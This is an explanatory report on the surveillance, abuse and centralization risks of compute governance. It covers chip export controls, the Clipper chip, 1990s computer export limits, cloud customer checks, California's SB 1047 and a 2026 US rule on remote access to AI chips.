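# Risks created by compute governance: surveillance, abuse and centralization

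## What compute governance is and what harms it might do

Compute governance means using control over AI chips, data centers and cloud services to monitor, direct or restrict the development of artificial intelligence. "Compute" is short for computing power. Governments already do this. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Supporters see chips as a rare physical means of controlling a technology that otherwise consists of code and data. Critics object that the same control lets governments and large companies watch private work, cut off people they dislike and keep competitors out.

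*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the main early account of both the uses and the dangers of compute governance. Its nineteen authors came from academia, civil society and industry, and several worked at OpenAI, a company that compute rules would cover. In their summary of the report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues said it was healthy for readers to suspect bias for that reason.

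### Chips, clouds and thresholds

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a data-center processor built to train and run large AI models. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine than to AI chips. Developers connect thousands of AI chips into a cluster, with links fast enough for them to work as one machine, and house it in a data center with heavy power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

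Most AI developers don't own data centers. They rent chips over the internet from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as "hyperscalers", dominate that market outside China. Providers bill for chips and hours, so they know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they generally don't know what the customer ran. Heim gives the example of Netflix, which rents computing from Amazon, a rival in video streaming, because it trusts encryption to keep Amazon out of its work. A rule that made providers look more closely at what customers run would put that trust at risk.

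Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which legal duties apply. Executive Order 14110 required US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) counted three or four existing models above the EU threshold.

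An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves 30% of that. At that rate, a run at the threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 94 million chip-hours, or some 195 days on 20,000 chips. It would cost roughly $520 million at their assumed price of $5.60 per chip-hour. They give a minimum of $100 million, which better fits GPT-4, a model they estimate used a fifth as much compute. Either cost would put the threshold far beyond the reach of any individual or university laboratory.

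An export license is government permission to export a controlled item to a particular country or buyer, or for a particular use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licenses. Firmware is the basic software inside a device that starts it and controls how its parts behave, and the manufacturer can often update it after the sale. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A chip that checks signatures on its firmware runs only firmware signed by the holder of the secret key.

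### Why chips make a good lever

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, because whoever physically holds them can disconnect a user, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or dataset once people have copied it. Chips are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and measure their speed. Finally, the supply of chips is concentrated. By the group's figures, which date from 2020 to 2023, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC depends on.

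These properties support three uses:

- Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies establish who their customers are, as banks do. The scheme would also warn officials of sudden advances in AI capabilities.
- Allocation means changing who gets computing power. The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to chips they could not otherwise afford. Export controls do the opposite for Chinese buyers.
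- Enforcement means using the hardware or the cloud to make people follow a rule. In one speculative design, a small processor on the chip holds a signed license that a regulator renews from time to time through firmware updates. If the license lapses, the chip slows down or stops.

Supply concentration makes all three easier, because a regulator has to deal with only a handful of companies. It also means that anyone who captures or coerces those companies can reach nearly every developer at once. Heim finds the cloud especially attractive because a provider can cut off a worrying customer at any moment, which is much harder once a chip has left the country. A provider could use the same power against a dissident or a competitor.

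### The harms the report's authors foresaw

Sastry and colleagues themselves list the dangers at some length. Almost everything on their list was a prediction in 2024, because governments had tried few of the measures.

The paper first discusses risks to personal privacy. People now use computers for medical, political and social matters, so a record of someone's computing can reveal almost anything about them. Reports from cloud providers on their customers could expose individuals as well as companies. The paper adds that most of its proposals target corporate developers, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk to consumers.

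Leaks of commercial and strategic information seem to me the more immediate worry in their account, because the targets are obvious.

AI companies increasingly keep secret how much compute they used to train a model, since a rival could use the figure to work out what it would cost to catch up. A regulator that collected these figures from every leading company would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and an employee who left the regulator for a company could take valuable knowledge with them. A leak could spread the capabilities that the reporting rule was meant to keep in check.

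Compute governance can do economic harm by making compute harder to get and use. Much of the digital economy, which US government researchers put at about 10% of national output, grew without anyone needing permission to run a program. If the threshold for customer checks is fixed, checks that cover only the largest compute users today could cover a sizable part of the AI industry later, as ordinary projects grow past it. Limits on chip production would raise prices, and buyers who already struggle to afford compute would be hurt most. Export controls also give the excluded country a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which weakens the controls over time.

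Concentrating power creates both technical and political risks, and the technical ones exist even if every official is honest. If a regulator can disable chips remotely, an intruder could gain the same ability, which could cause large financial losses or, in some settings, endanger lives. Central records of who computes what also attract intruders.

The political dangers involve people misusing lawful power. Companies may influence a regulator to serve their own interests, which economists call regulatory capture, and officials may use control of compute to entrench existing inequalities or suppress dissent. The authors cite a study of censorship in the Soviet bloc to support the concern about dissent. That study is evidence about centralized power in general, and how far it applies to chips depends on how much of ordinary life comes to rely on them. The authors also observed that existing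 cloud companies did not seem to use their control over computing for political purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future."

Even a design meant to spread power can do harm. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it. No party could then launch a dangerous run alone, but each could veto technical progress.

### Two early critics

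In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Adam Thierer (2023) of the free-market R Street Institute starts from "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and build unless there is a specific reason to intervene. Under the alternative, the precautionary principle, developers wait for a regulator's approval. Thierer thinks the harm from this is easy to miss because it consists of products nobody makes and lessons nobody learns by trial and error. He accepts precaution in some cases, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition.

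Thierer opposes controlling compute partly on practical grounds. Computing power, unlike uranium, has countless lawful uses, and governments were spending heavily to get more of it, so he expected them to ignore calls for a cap. He also objects to the surveillance involved. Because the same research can serve good and bad ends, an inspector looking for the bad would have to watch scientists' work in real time and judge every possible use. Researchers who feared for their trade secrets, or feared trouble with officials, would also drop useful projects. Thierer asks who would set up, fund and run such a system, and warns that it could lead to repressive state control of communication and movement while failing to stop rogue actors. His main target here was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of worldwide preventive policing, which goes far beyond a cloud company checking its customers. But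 Thierer saw the milder proposals as leading to the same result, and by September 2023 he was warning on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023) of "an all-out war on computation".

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, worried more about who would control the technology. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), he responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licenses for the most advanced models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't be misused, just as nobody can guarantee this for a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee would therefore have to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. People inside the company would still have the full model, which would make them very powerful if AI becomes very powerful.

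Everyone who wants power then has a reason to seek access to a leading model, whether through theft, bribery, a job at the company or the agency, or spending the roughly $100 million Howard thought one cost. A licensing board that decides who may build such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world." He conceded that the rules would do only modest harm if AI progress stalls, but he is alarmed by what they would do if the advocates of regulation are right about how powerful AI will become.

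Howard also argued that limits on training compute cannot work without policing personal computers, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, and these contain graphics processors, the same kind of hardware used to train models. He would instead regulate uses of AI by holding people liable for harm and requiring disclosure and safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

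Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to be part of any regime but doubt that these rules are enough. A thief can run a stolen model on relatively few chips, where inspectors are unlikely to find it, and a single use, such as designing a pathogen, could do harm that no later penalty can repair. If that is right, someone has to act before or during training, and chips are the easiest place to do so. Howard would reply that his account predicts that models will be stolen.

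### How much computing the controls would touch

Advocates respond to concerns about surveillance mainly by arguing that the controls would affect very little computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They propose to exclude consumer hardware. Heim guessed in his interview that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

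This is a good answer to the fear that inspectors will look into home computers, at least for controls that apply only to data centers. It is much less reassuring about privacy in the cloud, where one cluster may serve many customers, and it does almost nothing to address Howard's worry about concentration. If a tiny fraction of chips determines who can build the most capable AI, whoever controls those chips has the power he fears.

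The answer may also not hold for long. Howard wrote in 2023 that people around the world could already train a model together. Half a year later, Sastry and colleagues judged that training on massively scattered hardware was not yet technically feasible, though not impossible in principle. They also expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute needed for any given level of capability. Regulators could then extend the controls to smaller machines, in which case Thierer's objection would fully apply, or let the controls lapse for older capabilities and rely on other defenses. Sastry and colleagues favor the second option.

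### Questions for each case

The cases that follow differ a good deal in their technology and law, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

- Who sees what? A count of chip-hours, a customer's name and the contents of a training run are very different things to hand over.
- Who can stop whom? In 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's AI model Fable. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported that officials were right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, but had found that an export control was the only regulatory tool they could use.
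- Who gains? A rule can serve safety and still favor the companies that can best afford to comply.
- What limits the power? Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails, including judicial review, but a safeguard protects people only if someone outside the agency can invoke it.

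## Earlier attempts to control computers: the Clipper chip and 1990s export limits

The US government tried to build controls into computing hardware and to restrict sales of fast computers long before AI chips existed. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving officials a way to decrypt them. Through the 1990s it also required approval for sales of computers above a certain speed to countries such as China. Both policies raised the worries about surveillance and overreach that critics now raise about compute governance, and their outcomes are publicly documented.

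### How Clipper worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s it was becoming cheap enough to frustrate police wiretaps. The government's answer was to offer the public strong encryption and keep a spare key. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, described the system in September 1994 from close up. Miles Smid managed the program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of its outside reviewers. The scheme ran as follows:

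1. In a secure facility, technicians gave each chip an identification number and its own 80-bit secret, the unit key.
2. A computer split the unit key into two components and encrypted them. Neither component was any use without the other. NIST held one and a division of the Treasury held the other, and these two bodies were the "escrow agents".
3. When two people with Clipper devices made a call, the devices agreed on a fresh key for that call. Each chip also transmitted a short block of data containing the call's key, locked with the unit key, and the chip's identification number. A second key, common to all the chips, locked the whole block.
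4. Police who met encrypted traffic on a lawful wiretap used a special decryption machine to open the block and read the identification number.
5. They presented the number to both escrow agents with proof of legal authority, and a government attorney confirmed the wiretap. Officers from each agent then brought their component to the police. The machine rebuilt the unit key, recovered the call's key and decrypted the conversation.
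6. The police had to erase the unit key by the time their authority to listen ran out.

The designers tried to prevent insider abuse. People who programmed chips could not act as escrow officers or police, nobody needed to see a key, and the system kept audit records. But most of these protections were administrative procedures. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) includes replies to public comments, in which NIST acknowledged that the rule requiring two parties depended on administration and not on the chip. When a commenter noted that anyone who obtained a unit key could decrypt everything the device had ever sent or would send, NIST replied that the first chip had no controls against this but later ones could. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could bypass the escrow.

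### Who opposed it and why it failed

Twenty-two industry organizations and 276 individuals commented on the proposal, and nearly all opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of those comments, so the total partly reflects a campaign. Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step toward banning other encryption. Almost as many objected that the encryption algorithm was secret, so outsiders could not check it for weaknesses. Of the 22 industry organizations, 19 complained that the government had proposed the standard without giving details of the escrow system, and eight feared losing foreign customers.

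NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose new legal limits on encryption. It argued that the algorithm had to stay secret because manufacturers could otherwise use it without the escrow. Independent experts had examined the algorithm and found no significant risk of a hidden way in.

Those replies help explain why Clipper failed. Because the scheme was voluntary, criminals could use something else, as 20 of the individual commenters pointed out, and honest buyers had little reason to choose a product with a government key over one without. According to the Crypto Museum, AT&T's TSD-3600 telephone encryptor was the only product that ever used the chip. Clipper was defunct by 1996. NIST had expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

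As of September 1994, Clipper's escrow agents had not released any keys for operational use. There is therefore no documented case of officials abusing the escrowed keys, and the safeguards were never really tested.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Built-in access survived in telephone networks. The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires US telephone companies to design networks that allow court-ordered wiretaps. Thirty years later, a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into several of those companies.

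In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics (FBI and CISA 2024). The hackers had also copied material that "was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders" (quoted in TechTarget). ASIS International, a security association, reported that they had reached the systems through which telephone companies let police and intelligence agencies track people under court order.

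Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that officials at a December 2024 briefing declined to say how many companies or people were affected. The FBI would not tell reporters whether the hackers had reached classified material. Officials thought the hackers probably still had access, according to The Record. The confirmed theft of wiretap-related material does not establish that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls.

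Telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes, so the theft of those records, the largest known loss, could have happened without any wiretap law. The copied court-order material is better evidence against built-in access because it exists as a result of the government requiring that capability. It could show a foreign intelligence service whom American investigators are watching. Federal officials responded to the intrusions partly by advising Americans to use encrypted communications, whose spread had prompted Clipper.

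### A speed limit for exported computers

The 1990s export limits were meant to keep fast computers away from foreign nuclear weapons laboratories, missile programs and armies. Regulators rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a figure calculated from the computer's design rather than measured by timing it on real work. Today's export rules for AI chips use a related measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

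From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Buyers in the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq, could buy essentially nothing. The disputes were over the third tier of about 50 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traced the changes for Congress. The table shows the computer speed above which a sale to a civilian buyer in a country such as China required a license.

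| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the export limit on computers had been revised seven times since 1993 and had risen nearly a thousandfold. Most of the changes came in the two years before the report.

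Military buyers faced a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS from 1996. In 1997 it emerged that American companies had shipped computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese military users without licenses. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, whoever the buyer was. If no agency objected within ten days, the exporter could ship a computer below the civilian limit.

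Harold Johnson of the audit office reported the results of the first year or so at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). Of 938 proposed exports, agencies allowed 828 without a license and required license applications for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, denied six and returned 79 without action, which in practice blocked the exports. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, told the committee that the blocked sales included one to an Indian company running plutonium-producing reactors and another to a Chinese institute that made rocket casings. He thought a form and a ten-day wait were a trivial burden in exchange for stopping such sales.

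The U.S. Commerce Department had verified only 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that required a check after delivery, partly because China had not allowed inspections before June 1998.

### The Power Mac and the PlayStation

Consumer products reached the notification threshold in 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) put Motorola's 400-megahertz G4 processor, the chip in Apple's new Power Mac G4, at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, another desktop chip, at 2,130.

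Apple used this in its advertising. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes Steve Jobs as saying that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide." Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* likewise describes the rules as a ban. The rules GAO described were milder than that. A civilian in China could buy a Power Mac after the ten-day notice if no agency objected, and only a military or weapons-related buyer needed a license from the start. President Clinton had already announced in July that the notification threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000.

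The rule still burdened manufacturers. Dan Hoydysh, speaking for a coalition of computer companies, told the House hearing that the rules required manufacturers to name the final buyer, but they often sold through chains of distributors and did not know who that was at the time of export. Some lost sales, and some made their products less capable to stay under the limit.

Both the United States and Japan applied export rules to Sony's PlayStation 2. Sanger (1999), in *Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, reported in the New York Times that the Commerce Department had decided exporters would have to notify the US government before shipping the console to China. Japan imposed controls in spring 2000, first because of the console's encryption and then because officials thought its parts could be used in weapons. One newspaper compared its image processing to that of missile guidance systems.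 According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, the Japanese rule required a license for anyone taking more than $472 worth of such goods out of the country, so two consoles at $376 each would need one. CDRinfo reported that Sony already had permission to ship to the United States and Europe and called the restrictions little more than paperwork. Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, noted that the Japanese ministry was moving to simplify them by April 18.

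### Why the limits kept rising

Ordinary computers got faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop machines in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so the 1998 notification threshold would have covered nearly all of them.

Clustering weakened the export limits just as much. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because a country could link many uncontrolled computers into one powerful machine. People had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000, and one research center in India had a cluster. Clusters were an imperfect substitute, though, since officials at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, said they were harder to run than to build. The auditors also found MTOPS outdated because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the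 parts of a computer.

But technology doesn't explain every increase. The government justified the 2002 limit with an industry forecast that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. When GAO asked the ten companies in May 2002, only one was making such a server. In 1999, Milhollin had criticized a 1995 industry forecast on similar grounds. Regulators who depend on companies for technical facts can loosen a rule too early, which is a form of the regulatory capture that Sastry and colleagues feared.

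By 1999 the White House had stopped claiming that computers below the export limit were harmless. In a report to Congress, it found military uses for computers at every speed and set the new limits according to what it thought the government could still control.

### How far the comparisons reach

Clipper is a weaker precedent for AI chip controls than it first appears, because it would have given the government keys to the private conversations of potentially anyone with a telephone. Most proposals for AI chips concern industrial equipment in data centers, and checking a chip's location reveals nothing about anyone's conversations. The distinction is less clear for a chip that runs a chatbot, since people tell chatbots private things, but the control would have to read or copy what the chip processes to do comparable harm.

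Clipper's commercial failure is an imperfect guide to what would happen with AI chips. Buyers could ignore Clipper because other encryption was easy to find. AI chip buyers have far fewer alternatives to Nvidia, so a government could require a feature that few of them want. This makes the unanswered questions about Clipper's safeguards more pressing for AI chips. If someone holds a key that can disable chips remotely, it matters a great deal whether the hardware limits what that key can do or the only safeguard is officials following procedure. The Salt Typhoon hacks are a reason to plan for intruders as well as dishonest officials.

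The speed limits are a closer match, since they also controlled hardware by its performance. They became outdated quickly because a single desktop processor could exceed them, whereas no single consumer machine comes close to replacing the clusters that train leading AI models. In 1999, Stephen Bryen, a former Defense Department export control official, urged Congress to distinguish supercomputers by features such as the number of processors and how tightly they connect to memory, and to leave desktops alone. A similar rule for AI should last longer than the MTOPS limits did, unless the pooled training on home computers that Howard described becomes practical.

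How a limit should change over time depends on its purpose. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power of mass-market processors a few years later. Any fixed computing task can likewise be done on cheaper hardware as technology advances. A government that fears one particular AI capability will therefore have to extend its controls to smaller machines or let the controls lapse, as Sastry and colleagues prefer. If the aim is instead to keep a rival some years behind the leaders, regulators can leave consumer products alone by periodically reviewing the limit and raising it as technology advances.

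## Cloud customer checks and the 2026 remote-access rule

The export limits of the 1990s applied to computers that crossed a border. A company that rents chips over the internet can use a computer without importing it, and until recently US export law barely restricted this. Most proposals for regulating such rentals rely on know-your-customer checks, which require a provider to verify who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it, before serving it. US officials began working on such checks for cloud companies in 2021 but did not finish a rule. In November 2026 they finished a different rule, which requires a license before an overseas data center can provide large amounts of computing to companies with a Chinese parent.

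### From catching hackers to reporting AI training

President Trump ordered the first version of the customer checks on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could identify them. The order also let the department restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or opened from particular countries.

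In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a different use for customer checks. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, set to target developers of the most advanced models and adjusted as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on those customers and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because officials could limit a customer's computing use or suspend its access at any time.

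President Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. It also told the department to make foreign resellers of American cloud services check their customers' identities.

The department combined the two orders in a rule it proposed on January 29, 2024. The rule would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address and telephone number, the source of payment (including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet), and the internet address and time of each login. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify the people who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. Providers would have kept these records themselves for two years after the account closed, and would have routinely sent the government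 only the AI reports. Those reports would have been due within 15 days and would have covered the customer's details, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and end dates, and the customer's security practices.

The proposal departed furthest from Egan and Heim by setting no size threshold for identity checks. The checks would have covered anyone abroad who rented even a small virtual server, including on a free trial. Providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would have had to show that they weren't. A dissident might host a website on an American server because her own government can't reach it. The proposal would have required her to give the server's owner her name and payment details, which a thief could then have stolen or a court could have ordered the owner to hand over.

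Cloud companies and their trade associations objected mainly to the breadth and cost of the checks. They warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, and doubted that the checks would stop serious hackers, who can use stolen cards and false papers. Providers would also have trouble producing the AI reports, because they generally don't know what a customer is training.

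Biden left office in January 2025 with the rule unfinished. Trump revoked the AI order that month, which removed the basis for the training reports, but he did not revoke the 2021 order on identity checks. Because the proposal never took effect, its predicted harms and benefits remain untested.

### California's duties for cluster operators

California's legislature passed a state version in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill best known for the safety duties it placed on developers of very large models. One section dealt with data centers. It covered clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s running at top speed. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model that the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

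- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much computing again;
- keep a log of the internet addresses and times of access;
- hold records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

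These duties would have applied to American and foreign customers alike, so operators would not have had to sort them by nationality, and very few customers would have been affected. The shutdown duty was the most worrying part for anyone concerned about abuse, because it covered models already in use as well as those in training, and the section required a shutdown capability without specifying when an operator should use it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, and he did not cite the cluster duties as a reason.

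### What a provider can see without opening a file

The business-purpose question in SB 1047 relied on the customer telling the truth. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, examines how far a provider could check the answer using information it mostly already has. The paper proposes four roles for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against them. It argues that a provider can learn what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it uses without reading the work itself.

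The amount is the easier of the two. A provider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips on a customer's bill by their speed and the rental time. If a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations at top speed. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed, the total is about 9 × 10^24, just short of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider can therefore be confident that the customer did not reach 10^26 operations on these chips, but it can't tell whether the customer crossed the EU threshold without knowing how efficiently the chips ran. Power use helps the provider estimate that efficiency, because a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one.

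Patterns of activity over time show what type of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they exchange results every few seconds, so traffic between the servers is heavy and regular, and the servers' power draw tends to rise and fall together. When chips answer users' questions, small groups work largely independently, and the load varies with users' daily activity.

These signals don't reveal the training data, the code or what the model is for. A provider might see that a customer is training a large model but not know whether it will predict protein structures or write malware. The provider also sees only its own part of the work, so a customer who divides a project among several providers looks smaller to each of them. If the customer rents the chips out to someone else, the provider may not know who is using them.

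Even so, billing and network records are sensitive. The dates and size of a training run suggest when a company will release its next model and how much it spent. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop AI models, so a rule that made them study such patterns more closely would have them watching their competitors. *Governing Through the Cloud* favors collecting only what a particular rule needs, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

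### How the November 2026 rule works

The Commerce Department eventually began to regulate the cloud through its controls on chips. Its export control agency, BIS, had concluded in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. A data center outside China could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them. The new rule "materially narrows" this position without entirely overturning it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting out computing is still not an export in itself, but anyone who sends chips to a data center, or passes them on abroad, now needs a license if they know the data center will serve certain customers on a large scale.

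The customers in question are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on that embargo list, including Iran, Russia and Cuba, but China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, matters most. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the control as a logical extension of existing ones. BIS already required a license to supply advanced chips to such companies. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023 and notes that it covers their subsidiaries in other countries, as BIS reminded exporters in May 2026.

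"Large scale" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, or around 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains how the count works across several buildings. Data centers count as "linked" if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo serving Chinese customers would be under the threshold at each site, but over it if the sites were linked. The firm suggests that companies consider separating the computing they supply to these customers from the rest, and sending BIS comments on the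 threshold and the method of adding up capacity.

The license requirement can also arise after a sale. If the operator in Osaka bought its chips for Japanese customers and a year later signs a contract with a Hong Kong company for 800 of them, the operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. The requirement still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server, and the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content doesn't apply.

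The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of American chips. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users of online shops and social media. It also requires licenses for chip exports to five more countries and repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

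The control does not seem to cover renting chips inside the United States, because a chip in a Virginia data center has never been exported. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting there. The House has passed a more general bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

### The security case

The main argument for the rule is consistency. If the United States won't let a company buy advanced chips, there is little point in letting it use the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, says the rule is meant to align the protections on remote access with those on physical shipments. The rule lists dangers the government associates with this computing power,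 including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the rule an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands."

Chinese companies were already renting such chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sold computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips into China. The new rule deals only with renting out chips, which was generally lawful in Malaysia under the old BIS position. Smuggling them into China was already illegal.

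The threshold looks low compared with the largest training runs. On the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used, 760 H100s would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. But a developer can train a capable model with far less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections. That is about five months on 760 H100s. A much higher threshold would have let Chinese developers train a model like V3 on rented chips without anyone applying for a license.

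However, treating a rental like a sale gives up some oversight. A cloud provider can monitor renters and cut them off, but it can do neither to someone using a chip in Shenzhen. If the rule drives Chinese companies from Malaysian data centers to domestic ones with Chinese chips, American officials will know less about what those companies are doing, and Chinese chip makers will gain customers. How many companies move will depend on how BIS uses its discretion over licenses, which it has had little time to show.

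### Judging customers by their parent company

Critics can object that a headquarters test ignores how a customer will use the chips. Suppose a Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai wants 1,000 H100s to train a model that reads medical scans. Its provider needs a license. The rule would not require one for a company without such a parent, even if that company used the same chips to develop hacking tools. The rule treats a customer as a risk because a government might pressure its parent. That may be reasonable for a state-owned laboratory, but it is much less so for a startup whose founders have moved abroad. The AI company Manus, for instance, moved its head office from China to Singapore in 2025. Providers will have to decide how a move like that affects whether they need a license.

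Judging customers by their work would be fairer to some of them but worse for privacy. To determine whether a model was for medicine or weapons, a provider would have to look at the customer's data and code or trust whatever the customer said. An outsider can identify a customer's corporate parent from documents. The 2026 rule is also less intrusive than the 2024 proposal in one important respect, because its threshold of 760 chips leaves out nearly all individuals and small businesses, including a dissident who runs a website.

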